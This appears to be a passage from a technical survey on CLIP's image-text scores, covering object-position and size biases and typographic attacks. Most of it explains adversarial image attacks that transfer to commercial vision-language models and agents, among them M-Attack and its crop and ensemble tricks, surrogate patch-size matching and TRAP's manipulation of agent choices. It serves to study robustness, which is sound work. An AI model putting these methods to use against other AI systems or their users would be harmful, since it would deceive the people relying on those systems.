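Chew and colleagues looked for the missing objects in the embedding itself with SpLiCE, a method that describes an image embedding as a sum of a few word embeddings. Let $x$ be the image embedding, and let the columns of $C$ be the text embeddings of many words. SpLiCE finds non-negative weights $w$ that minimize

$$\lVert Cw - x\rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

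The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second sets small weights to exactly zero, which leaves most weights at zero. For a photograph with a toy-sized dog in the middle of a table, the largest weights were 0.121 for "table", 0.035 for "desk" and 0.034 for "dog", and "puppy" was also in the top eight. With the dog at the edge, "table" rose to 0.145, and "dog" and "puppy" both dropped out of the top eight. Their absence shows that their contribution is small, but the embedding may still contain information about dogs.

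The team then compared attention maps from the last layer. The class token attended mostly to a table in the centre, while other vectors still attended to a bottle and a socket near it. The team concluded that the network has the information about off-centre objects but loses it in pooling. The maps are only examples, but the team also tested the idea by setting the class token's attention to itself to zero in the last layer and dividing that weight among the patches in proportion to their existing weights.

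Their other remedy uses a separate object detector to find objects and draws red boxes around them. The averages for both remedies, in percent, are:

| Test | Change | Central | Off-centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp, 17 models | none | 70.1 | 33.1 |
| What'sUp, 17 models | red boxes | 63.2 | 40.8 |
| What'sUp, 4 models | none | 77.6 | 41.3 |
| What'sUp, 4 models | attention moved to patches | 82.2 | 50.2 |
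| GRID, 4 models | none | 25.5 | 22.1 |
| GRID, 4 models | red boxes | 24.6 | 19.8 |
| GRID, 4 models | attention moved to patches | 26.0 | 22.7 |

Red boxes raised accuracy on off-centre objects in What'sUp but lowered it by almost as much on central ones. The effect varied widely between models. Off-centre accuracy rose by 40 points for EVA02 at 336 pixels and fell by 10 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. On GRID, the boxes lowered accuracy in every case.

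Moving the attention never lowered the off-centre average, but it mostly helped the two smaller models. The average rose from 31.9% to 49.2% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, but only from 76.7% to 77.3% for its ViT-L/14. The patches keep their relative weights, so this remedy doesn't favour the edge over the centre. It also raised accuracy for central objects and left the difference on GRID unchanged. The gain supports the claim that patches hold information missing from the pooled vector, but the preference for the centre mostly remains.

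Chew and colleagues say that simply averaging the patch vectors doesn't work because CLIP's training fitted the final linear map only to the class token.

### Large and dominant objects

An object's size also affects how much it influences the score. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) rendered about 190,000 pictures, each with two to five everyday objects whose sizes they controlled. They then found the single-object picture whose embedding was most similar to that of the whole scene. In scenes with one large and three small objects, that picture showed the large object 60% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with the 25% expected if size had no effect.

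OpenAI's CLIP had one of the weaker preferences, at 65.2%. Its four percentages are all multiples of 1/23, so they may come from very few scenes. On photographs from MSCOCO, the preference for the largest of four objects was much weaker, at 37% to 44% across six models. It was 45% to 51% when the team compared the photographs with the objects' names instead of with other pictures.

Abbasi and colleagues attribute the preference to the number of patches an object covers. In the simplified sum above, an object that covers four times as many patches contributes four times as much if the weights are equal. They also measured the class token's attention in 8,000 scenes with one large and two small objects, and the large object received more of it.

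In real photographs, the largest object is often also in the centre and the main subject of the caption. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that CLIP typically identifies about one object per MSCOCO photograph, although the photographs have 2.9 labelled categories on average. The paper also measured mean average precision, which is high when, for each category, photographs that contain it rank above those that don't. CLIP reached 36.9%, compared with 78.5% for an ordinary network trained on the dataset's labels.

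The count of one object is partly a result of how the team converted the cosines into probabilities, which add up to 1 over all 80 categories. As with the dog and wolf captions, a slightly higher cosine for one object then leaves almost no probability for another, even if both are in the picture.

Random crops give more direct evidence that the pooled vector gives too little weight to secondary objects. Chen and colleagues cropped each training photograph 20 times, scored every crop and kept the best score for each category, with a small deduction to limit false alarms. With a larger CLIP model, this raised mean average precision on MSCOCO from 64.9% to 70.6%. In a crop, a small object takes up more of the picture, and the dominant object may be missing.

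The objects that CLIP found hardest to recognize included toothbrushes, handbags and spoons, which are usually not the main subject of a photograph. Activation maps, which show the regions that contribute to a category, also overlapped. The map for "motorcycle" included the rider, and in a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covered part of the dog. CLIP's evidence for an object can therefore include other things that tend to appear with it.

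The score depends mainly on whatever takes up most of the picture, whether that is an object or a setting. *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes* (2021) compared one-word labels for scenes and objects and found that CLIP preferred the scene label in 63% of cases. For a resort with many people in the foreground, CLIP gave "person" 96% and "resort" 3%. When the people were snowboarding in the background, it gave "resort" 99% and "snowboard" 1%.

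### Shape and texture

The score can depend on an object's shape or on its texture. Researchers separate the two with cue-conflict pictures, which combine the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) takes the answers that name either thing and measures shape bias as the share that name the one whose shape is shown.

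The paper concludes that CLIP tends to favour shape over texture, but the preference can be slight. A ViT-L/14 trained on 80 million image-text pairs had a shape bias of 0.54, so 46% of its correct answers matched the texture. The smaller ViT-B/32, trained on the same data, had a bias of 0.63. Fine-tuning on ImageNet moved the models towards texture, and fine-tuning at a higher resolution moved them further.

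With values like these, an edit could probably raise the score for "zebra" by adding stripes to a horse without changing its outline, though people would see a striped horse. The cue-conflict test records only which category ranks first, so it doesn't measure how much shape and texture each contribute to the cosine.

### Written words

Text is the local detail that most easily overrides the rest of a picture. Ramesh and colleagues used a well-known example, a Granny Smith apple with a paper label that reads "iPod". Among three captions, their CLIP model gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%. At a logit scale of 100, this means the cosine similarity for "iPod" was only about 0.085 higher. The effect depends on the word, since "Granny Smith" still got 94.33% when the label read "pizza".

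When given the embedding of the "iPod" picture, DALL-E 2's decoder still produced apples and never iPods. The embedding apparently contained both the apple and the word, but comparing two cosines gave a nearly certain wrong answer. However, the decoder also received noise recovered from the original photograph, and some of the apple may have come from that noise.

A larger test, *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), uses 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". Each photograph also has one copy with the word covered up and another with the word added digitally in a standard font. Each model chose between the object and the word, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

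| Model | Word covered | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA with an 8-billion-parameter language model | 98.1% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| LLaVA with a 34-billion-parameter language model | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

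Across 99 encoders, a handwritten word in the picture lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The best-known CLIP model did far worse, labeling the picture with the handwritten word about two times out of three.

Both LLaVA systems in the table use that OpenAI encoder. With the larger language model, LLaVA identified the object in 84.9% of the photographs, so the encoder's output must contain information about the object even when its cosine similarity is higher with the word. The apples that DALL-E 2's decoder produced are consistent with this.

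The training data also make a large difference. With a fixed ViT-B/16 design, accuracy on the handwritten notes ranged from 68.4% to 91.8% across ten training sets. More data did not necessarily help, since the extra-large version of one collection gave 68.4% and the smaller version 80.1%. Training on more captioned pictures may make a model better at reading text in images.

Two papers from 2026 show that the problem persists. *Not What You Asked For* tests it with printed stickers on a household robot that uses CLIP. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, by Liu, Ye and colleagues, tests five CLIP variants and traces the effect to particular attention heads. A head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel within a layer, each with its own weights.

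To find the heads that respond to writing, Liu and colleagues broke down each head's output into many separate features. The pictures that activate an object feature look alike, for instance because they all show cats. Those that activate a writing feature can look completely different and share only similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". As a second test, the team added text at known places and computed how extra attention to each patch would change a feature. If $b$ is now the feature's activation, $g_t$ the match of patch $t$ with that feature, and $s_t$ the patch's raw attention score before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, then

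$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_t} = a_t\,(g_t - b).$$

The result is positive for patches that match the feature better than the weighted average does. In a head that responds to writing, these are mainly the patches with text.

The team then moved the attention in these heads from the patches to the class token. This improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words by up to 46.9%, the best result across five models and four test sets, and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most about 1%. A refined version suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on pictures without text. Since accuracy recovers when the writing has less influence, the object must already be represented elsewhere in the network.

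Text can be added to an image by changing only a few patches, without altering the object, which helps explain why Fort and Whitaker had to penalize visible text in their generated scenes.

### Using relevance maps in the loss

A relevance map estimates how much each patch contributes to the current score, usually by combining attention weights with their gradients. The same calculation gives a value for each word of the caption.

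Paiss, Chefer and Wolf (2022), in *No Token Left Behind*, added such values to the loss. They started from a failure of StyleCLIP's search. For "A person with purple hair", it changed the colour of the shirt and the background, because the score can rise when purple appears anywhere. Their extra term rewards high relevance for the words that describe the edit. If $S$ is the set of those words, here "purple" and "hair", and $R(s)$ is the relevance of word $s$, the term is

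$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} = -\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} R(s).$$

Forty-six people rated edits from 1 to 5, but only in cases where the two methods gave different results. For purple hair, the rating for how well the picture matched the prompt rose from 1.17 with StyleCLIP to 2.29 with the other method. For "A man with a beard" it rose from 2.92 to 4.28. The ratings for keeping the person's identity fell from 4.13 to 3.51 for purple hair and from 3.61 to 2.23 for the beard, partly because StyleCLIP often left difficult pictures almost unchanged, which preserves identity.

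This term works through the words and doesn't specify any place in the picture. For that, Paiss and colleagues used the image side of the map. The user draws a box for each object, and the program turns the relevance map for that object's caption into a mask with values $r_p$ between 0 and 1. With $m_p = 1$ inside the box and 0 outside, the overlap is

$$\frac{2\sum_p m_p\, r_p}{\sum_p m_p + \sum_p r_p}.$$

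The overlap is 1 if the relevant region matches the box exactly. The program adjusts an image generator's latent code to raise both this overlap and the CLIP similarity.

A simpler approach is to black out everything outside the box before computing the score. This rewards an object inside the box but puts no penalty on the object continuing outside it, or on a second copy elsewhere. Paiss and colleagues compared their loss with this masked score, and with the masked score plus the ordinary one, on 100 layouts from MSCOCO:

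| Measure | Masked score | Masked and ordinary score | Relevance loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of relevance map and box (F1) | 40.5 | 24.3 | 62.6 |
| Average precision from an object detector | 8.0 | 5.4 | 26.2 |
| Average precision, looser overlap required | 18.0 | 15.4 | 56.5 |

F1 combines how much of the relevant region lies inside the box with how much of the box that region fills. F1 is weak evidence because the relevance loss optimizes the same maps that F1 evaluates. The detector, DETR, is a separate network that was not used in the optimization, so its results are better evidence that recognizable objects appeared in roughly the right places.

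Relevance maps have their own errors. For example, "cat" and "dog" overlap in the maps by Chen and colleagues. The maps are also computed from the pixels, so an optimizer could presumably produce a picture with a correct map and the wrong content. This is less likely when the optimizer searches the latent codes of a trained generator, as Paiss and colleagues did, than when it can change each pixel freely.

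### Scores for patches, crops and regions

Another way to locate the evidence is to compare each patch vector with the caption, which gives a map of scores. But CLIP's training never matched individual patches with captions, and after several layers of attention, a patch vector also contains information from other parts of the picture. A high score at one position therefore doesn't prove that the object the caption describes is there.

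A crop avoids this mixing because the encoder receives only the pixels inside it. It also makes a small object larger relative to the picture, which helped Chen and colleagues find secondary objects. Attackers also use local crops to make a change work on other models. However, cropping removes the surrounding context, and using many crops makes it more likely that one scores highly by accident.

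Other methods match parts of a caption with parts of the picture. *ComCLIP* (2022) considers the subject, verb and object separately. On SVO-Probes, a test in which the wrong picture differs in one of these three, it raised the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-L/14 from 85.5% to 86.6%, and by similar amounts on two other samples. *Compositional Image-Text Matching and Retrieval by Grounding Entities* (2025) also matches individual entities. For "a man is swinging a racket", it scored the correct picture 0.2260 and a picture with a different action 0.2101. ComCLIP scored them 0.2153 and 0.2182, so it chose the wrong picture.

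The gain is probably small because region scores can confirm that there is a man and a racket but not that he is swinging it, which is a relation between them that neither region shows alone. Each region also goes through the same encoder, so a written word inside it can override the object, just as in a whole picture.

### Editing one object

None of these studies directly measured how the score responds when only one object in a photograph changes, so what follows about such edits is inference. Suppose someone wants to turn a small teapot near the edge of a kitchen photograph into a vase, and uses the whole picture's similarity to "a kitchen with a vase" as the target. A perfect edit might barely raise the score, because the teapot covers few patches and the class token gives them little weight. An optimizer that can change every pixel would probably raise the score more by altering the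 table in the centre or by writing "vase" somewhere in the picture.

Allowing changes only inside a mask around the teapot keeps the rest of the photograph the same. The optimizer can still add letters, a vase-like texture or adversarial grain inside the mask, so restrictions on how the pixels may change are just as necessary as they are without it.

Scoring a crop would give the object more influence on the score. If the teapot is 32 pixels wide in the resized photograph, it covers about one of the 49 patches in a ViT-B/32. In a crop 64 pixels wide, enlarged to 224, it covers about 12. But a crop that small contains little of the kitchen, so its score can't show whether the vase suits its surroundings. Combining a mask, a crop score and a whole-picture score would cover more of these requirements than any one of them alone.

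The whole-picture score is weak evidence of whether the teapot became a vase, because it can rise without that change and, for an object this small, can stay the same despite it. A safer check would use a detector that played no part in the optimization, as Paiss and colleagues did, and compare the unedited regions pixel by pixel.

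## Carrying the change over to other vision-language models

A picture may score highly on the encoder used to make it only because it exploits that encoder's weaknesses. A stricter test is to show the picture to a model that had no part in making it and ask what it depicts. If that model also describes the target, the two models must be responding to something in common, even if no person can see it.

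The models in these tests answer in free text, so after an attack on a photograph of a dog, a model may still describe the dog, describe the target, or describe something else. Only a description of the target shows that the target's content has transferred. *Chain of Attack* (2024) found that it was much easier to make large models give an unrelated answer than the intended one.

### Matching a caption or matching a picture

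In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of setting the target. Their method, known as AttackVLM, starts from an ImageNet photograph and a randomly chosen MSCOCO caption. The first version raises the cosine between the photograph's embedding and the caption's embedding. The second has the image generator Stable Diffusion draw the caption and then raises the cosine with the embedding of that drawing. With $h(c)$ for the drawing, the two objectives are

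$$\max_x\,\cos\big(f(x), g(c)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_x\,\cos\big(f(x), f(h(c))\big).$$

Matching the caption and matching the drawing both had a budget of 8/255. On CLIP's ViT-B/32, the unaltered photographs had an average similarity of 0.142 to their target captions, and the drawings averaged 0.313. Matching the caption raised the photographs' average to 0.570, while matching the drawing raised it only to 0.302, about the score of a real picture of the target.

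The order reversed when the team gave the pictures to other models. They asked each model what the picture showed and measured the similarity between its answer and the target caption, using CLIP's text encoders:

| Model answering | Unaltered photograph | Matched to the caption | Matched to the drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
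| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

The first column shows that two unrelated sentences score 0.39 to 0.46, so a score of 0.48 means almost no effect. Matching the drawing worked better than matching the caption on all six models, although neither did much on LLaVA and Img2Prompt. The size of the difference for BLIP is uncertain because BLIP and BLIP-2 have the same caption-matching scores to three decimals with each of five text encoders, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

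Zhao, Pang and colleagues suggest that optimizing the image-text score directly overfits the surrogate model. They also cite evidence that image-text models treat a caption as a loose collection of words, which would make the caption's embedding an unreliable target.

The modality gap is a more specific possible explanation, though the experiment doesn't test it. The embedding of a photograph that scores 0.570 with a caption has moved part of the way across the gap, where hardly any real picture has an embedding. Other models' encoders weren't trained to respond in the same way to the pixel patterns that move it there. The drawing's embedding lies among those of ordinary pictures, so an optimizer can approach it using patterns that real pictures of the target share. The drawing also specifies details that the caption doesn't, such as colours and layout, and these may help too. An experiment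 could separate the explanations by shifting the caption's embedding into the image region before using it as the target.

Transfer can also be the first step of a different attack. The team then queried the model under attack with many slightly different versions of a picture and used the answers to estimate which changes would help the attack. This raised LLaVA's score from 0.400 to 0.542. But this attack uses information from the model itself, so the gain isn't evidence that the two models process images similarly.

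### Matching random crops

AttackVLM hardly worked on commercial models. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) retested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 with a budget of 16/255, and it succeeded at most 2% of the time.

They first looked at how such attacks fail. The pixel changes in failed pictures were spread almost evenly over the allowed range, without recognizable structure. The models often gave vague answers, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Among failed attacks, the share of vague answers depended strongly on the model:

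| Model answering | AttackVLM | AnyAttack | SSA-CWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6% | 13% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 | 11% | 13% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 45% | 76% | 75% |

Two other transfer attacks, AnyAttack and SSA-CWA, combine several surrogates. A vague answer suggests that the perturbation disturbed the model's vision component without conveying the target. Vague answers were common from Gemini 2.0, while GPT-4o more often gave a definite answer unrelated to the target.

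The team's own method, M-Attack, changes what the optimizer compares. At every step it takes a random crop of the picture, enlarges it to full size and moves its embedding towards that of the target picture, or of a random crop of the target picture. If $y$ is the target picture, $a$ and $b$ are random crops and $f_j$ is one of several encoders, the objective is

$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{a,b,j}\Big[\cos\big(f_j(a(x)),\, f_j(b(y))\big)\Big],$$

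within the perturbation budget. This is close to the averaging over crops in VQGAN-CLIP, which weakens patterns that work in only one position, except that the target is a picture and there are several encoders.

Each crop has to resemble the target on its own, and because the crops overlap, changes that help one crop have to remain useful in the next. Central pixels fall into more crops than pixels near the edge. If the crop were half as wide and half as high as the picture and placed at random, it would always include the centre, but only one crop in 16 would include a point near a corner, an eighth of the way in from both edges. The changes therefore build up in the middle, which also matches the bias of CLIP-type encoders toward central objects.

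Cropping the altered picture is the essential part. Leaving out the crop of the target picture made only a marginal difference. Rotating or shifting the altered picture, which also removes part of it, gave decent results, while random colour changes did not.

The second part of M-Attack is the ensemble, a set of encoders that the program optimizes against together. A pattern that exploits one set of weights probably has little effect on another, so optimizing the average score favours patterns that several encoders respond to. Li and colleagues used three CLIP models with patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels. The models with small patches produced perturbations with finer detail, while the model with large patches produced perturbations with better overall structure. Using a single encoder instead lowered success by about 40%.

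### What counts as success

M-Attack measures success in two ways, which give quite different impressions. For the first, the model under attack describes both the altered picture and the target picture. A language model then rates how similar the two descriptions are, and a rating above 0.3 counts as a success.

For the second, people wrote a few keywords for each target picture, such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o then judged how many of them the description of the altered picture contained, in meaning if not in wording. The team checked a fifth of these judgments by hand. These are the results for 100 pictures at 16/255:

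| Model | Similar description | At least a quarter of keywords | At least half | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |

The headline figure of over 90% on three OpenAI models comes from the first column, which counts descriptions that at least loosely resembled the target's. At most a fifth of the answers contained all the keywords. That strict count is probably too low, because even a good description of the target picture can leave out a keyword. The loosest keyword count is somewhat too high, since AttackVLM matched a keyword in 4% to 9% of cases but almost never succeeded by the first measure. The middle column is perhaps the fairest summary, and by that count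 GPT-4o reported the main content of the target about half the time.

This is a large effect for a change that leaves the source image plainly visible, but it needs a much larger perturbation than an attack on the surrogate itself, where 1/255 was enough for 93% of photographs on ImageBind. By the first measure, M-Attack at 4/255 succeeded 26% of the time on GPT-4o, 11% on Gemini 2.0 and 1% on Claude 3.5. At 8/255, it succeeded 82%, 46% and 5% of the time.

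o1 works through a problem in text before it answers, but it did no better than GPT-4o. Li and colleagues suggest that this reasoning takes place only in text, while the vision component is similar to that of the ordinary model. If the encoder passes on a description of the wrong picture, reasoning about that description can't easily recover the right one.

### The highest similarity and the lowest success

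The most informative experiment for CLIP similarity compares M-Attack's crops with ordinary matching of the whole picture. For each method, Li and colleagues used the surrogate models to measure the final similarity between the whole altered picture and the whole target picture. They also measured how often commercial models described the target when shown the altered picture. Matching the whole picture gave the highest similarity but the lowest success rate.

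Whole-picture matching achieves the higher whole-picture similarity because that is what it optimizes, but the extra similarity did not help on other models, or even hurt. Part of the score must have come from patterns that only the surrogates respond to, because if the score measured the amount of target content in a picture, a higher score would lead other models to report the target more often. The crops make many of those patterns useless to the optimizer, so it reaches a lower score, using patterns that more models share.

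The comparison covers only a few methods, and it doesn't show that higher similarity reduces success. Within M-Attack, 200 further optimization steps improved success by roughly 10% on Gemini and Claude, and presumably also raised the crops' similarity. Similarity is informative when comparing images made by the same method, but when the methods differ, other models can identify the lower-scoring image as the target.

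AttackVLM fits this pattern. Matching the caption gave almost twice the CLIP similarity of matching the drawing, and worse transfer.

### Steadier gradients and newer models

In February 2026, much of the same team introduced M-Attack-V2 in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from the finding that, in the first method, the gradients from two successive crops were almost at right angles, although the crops usually share many pixels and their gradients on those pixels should be largely similar. Even when the shared area was just under 80% of the area the two crops covered together, the cosine between their gradients was below 0.1.

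The gradients are unstable mainly because the vision transformer divides the image into a grid of patches. When the crop shifts by a few pixels, every patch contains a slightly different piece of the picture, which changes attention throughout the network and, with it, the gradient. As a result, M-Attack's updates partly undid one another. ResNet-50, a convolutional network without such a grid, had much more stable gradients.

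M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of several crops before each update. If a single crop's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ and the gradients of different crops have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the variance of an average over $K$ crops is at most

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.2, for example, averaging five crops would reduce the variance to 36% of its original value, and no number of crops could bring the bound below 20%. In the experiments, the cosine between successive gradients rose from almost zero to about 0.2. The method also adds a few pictures similar to the target, so that the optimization targets a group of related embeddings rather than the peculiarities of one image. It carries past gradients forward and uses a different set of encoders.

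These are the results for 100 pairs of source and target pictures at 16/255, by the similarity of the descriptions:

| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | All keywords, M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 100% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 97% | 22% |
| Claude 4.0 | 8% | 30% | 4% |

The improvement on Claude is too large to be chance, but the one on GPT-5 amounts to two pictures. More reasoning effort made no consistent difference to GPT-5, as the attack succeeded in 100%, 96% and 99% of cases at low, medium and high effort. o3, which can use tools to examine a picture, treated some images as suspicious and zoomed in on them, but the attack still succeeded in 98% of cases.

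A later revision of the paper covers models from further into 2026, and adds a run with 1,000 pairs for most of them:

| Model | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | not tested | not tested |
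| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |

OpenAI's newest models resist the attack better than GPT-5 did, but the problem remains. The larger run is the better guide, and all the rates for M-Attack-V2 are lower in that run, by up to 15 points.

Results on 100 pairs can also vary a lot between runs. GPT-6 Luna's rate under M-Attack-V2 is 76% in the main comparison, but 58% and 72% in two other tests in the same paper that appear to use the same settings. A difference of 5 or 10 points between methods on these models is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

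The judge is another source of uncertainty. GPT-4o rated the older models' answers and GPT-6.1 Sol rated the newer ones', so a stricter judge may account for some of the drop from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol is also one of the models under attack. GPT-6 Astra, also under attack, wrote the keywords for 900 of the 1,000 targets. On the other 100, verdicts based on its keywords agreed with verdicts based on human keywords 87% to 93% of the time. This agreement is good, but errors of several points are still possible.

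### Why models differ so much

It would be easy to conclude from the 2025 results that Claude had a more robust vision component than GPT or Gemini. Zhao, Li and colleagues found evidence for a different explanation when they chose their ensemble. They ran the attack with pairs of surrogates that had the same patch size:

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP models, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
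| Two DINOv2 models, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| Two CLIP models, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP models, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |

The attack almost never worked on Claude 3.7 when the surrogate models used small patches, but it succeeded 70% of the time when both surrogates used large ones. For GPT-4o and Gemini, small patches worked better. Much of Claude's apparent robustness therefore came from a mismatch between its vision component and the usual surrogates. Claude 3.7 may have processed pictures at a coarser scale, but Anthropic hasn't published its design, and the surrogate pairs differ in more than patch size.

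The same table explains much of M-Attack-V2's improvement over M-Attack on Claude. M-Attack-V2 uses four CLIP models, two of them with 32-pixel patches, while M-Attack used three, only one of which had patches that size. Without averaging over crops or the additional target pictures, M-Attack-V2's success rate on Claude 3.7 fell only from 67% to 62%, still well above the 35% that M-Attack reached on the same model with extended reasoning. It fell further, to 46%, when M-Attack-V2 used M-Attack's simpler rule for updating the pixels. Steadier gradients, the paper's main theme, seem to contribute less than either the new ensemble or the update rule.

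DINOv2 learned from images without captions, yet pictures optimized on it still made GPT-4o describe the target 91% of the time. The transfer therefore can't depend only on how CLIP links pictures to text. It more likely depends on visual structure that many encoders learn, however they were trained.

Earlier work on open models also suggested that the encoder matters. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) found that altered pictures carried over between vision-language models that use the same image encoder. *Chain of Attack* found larger models harder to attack, but size alone can't explain why GPT-5 was far more vulnerable in the commercial tests than LLaVA had been in the AttackVLM tests. Both the attacks and the choice of surrogates had improved a great deal between those tests.

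Differences in image encoders explain the results on the newest models better than differences between companies do. The success rate was 30% on Claude 4.0, the hardest target in its group, but 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the easiest in the later group. OpenAI's models became harder targets over the same period. A stricter judge might explain one of these changes but not both. More likely, the companies changed how their models process images, and the surrogates now match Anthropic's models better and OpenAI's worse. Adding DINOv2 and a small open vision-language model to the ensemble raised success on the three GPT-6 models by another 7 to 14 points, which suggests that some of their resistance also depends on which surrogates are used.

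A low success rate is only weak evidence that a model is robust. It shows that one set of surrogates matches the model poorly, and a later attacker may find a better set.

### How visible and how durable the change is

The usual budget in these experiments, 16/255, allows each pixel value to change by about 6% of the full brightness range. Nobody would notice a change one-sixteenth that size. Zhao, Li and colleagues showed people 50 pictures, half of them altered by M-Attack-V2, and asked them to pick out the altered ones. At 16/255, they found 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly suspected 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they found 27% of the altered pictures and wrongly suspected 7% of the clean ones.

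People told to look for changes can thus find many of them, and people who aren't looking would presumably notice fewer. The study tested only whether people could tell that a picture had been altered, not what they thought it showed. At 8/255, where the change is harder to see, the attack succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 98% of the time on Grok 4.7. Zhao, Pang and colleagues had earlier made AttackVLM's perturbations ten times stronger and looked at them by themselves. Neither they nor a captioning model found anything related to the target. M-Attack's perturbations have more structure, but the published pictures still look like the source image.

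Although the change is faint, it often survives JPEG compression. After compression at a common quality level, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-4o, 68% on Claude 3.7 and 82% on Gemini 2.5. DiffPure, a stronger treatment, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which tends to replace unusual patterns with typical ones. Mild DiffPure treatment lowered the three rates to 72%, 20% and 56%, and strong treatment lowered them all to between 6% and 8%.

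A real object of reasonable size would probably survive the mild dose, so the target content in these pictures is much more fragile than the content a person sees. The strong dose nearly redraws the picture and could also change real details.

### Classifiers that have nothing to do with CLIP

All the models discussed so far produce text, and most of them probably contain an encoder trained on captioned pictures. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single CLIP model can also serve as the surrogate for ordinary image classifiers, which learn a fixed list of categories from labelled photographs.

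Their method, UnivIntruder, looks for one perturbation that works on many pictures. The attacker knows the names of all the categories but has neither the classifier nor its training pictures, and uses a public collection of other photographs instead. For a photograph $x$ with label $c$, a perturbation $\delta$ and a target category $c^*$, the method raises

$$\cos\Big(f\big(a(x+\delta)\big)-f(x),\;\; g(c^*)-g(c)\Big)$$

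relative to the same quantity for all the other categories, where $a$ is a random change of scale, rotation or position. This is essentially the directional loss from StyleGAN-NADA, with a fixed pattern of pixels in place of a retrained generator.

Xu and colleagues tested 85 classifiers on four collections. The highest success rates were 99.4% on CIFAR-10, 98.2% on CIFAR-100, 92.1% on Caltech-101 and 85.1% on ImageNet. Success rates reached 84% on image search services such as Google and Baidu, and 80% on vision-language models including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. These are maximums, so a typical classifier may be considerably harder to fool. A classifier has to choose from a fixed list of categories, so the perturbation only has to make the target score higher than the other categories, which is easier than making a model name the target without a list.

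Still, the success on classifiers without a text encoder supports Ilyas and colleagues' idea that different networks learn some of the same faint patterns. A pattern that helps match pictures to captions can also help sort pictures into labelled categories. One perturbation also has to work on many photographs, so it can't depend much on the details of any single photograph.

The result may also help explain why matching a caption transferred so badly in AttackVLM. UnivIntruder also uses texts as targets, but its directional loss largely avoids the modality gap, and it transfers better. This suggests, though only weakly, that the gap was part of AttackVLM's problem, because the two studies differ in many other ways, including the random transformations and the type of model under attack.

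### Changing a choice instead of a description

An altered picture can also affect what a model does without making it name a different object. TRAP, a 2025 method, targets software agents that choose one picture from several, as a shopping assistant might. To get the agent to choose a particular picture, TRAP moves that picture's CLIP embedding towards a text describing desirable qualities and uses a diffusion model to generate an image from the result. The changes are therefore part of the visible picture.

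A test of which picture an agent chooses measures something different from M-Attack's test. An agent can prefer a picture because it looks sharper or more attractive while still describing its content correctly, and a person might have the same preference. To show that the agent's choice comes from a quirk of the embedding, researchers would have to give people the same pictures and see whether they choose differently.

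## What the score misses in a caption

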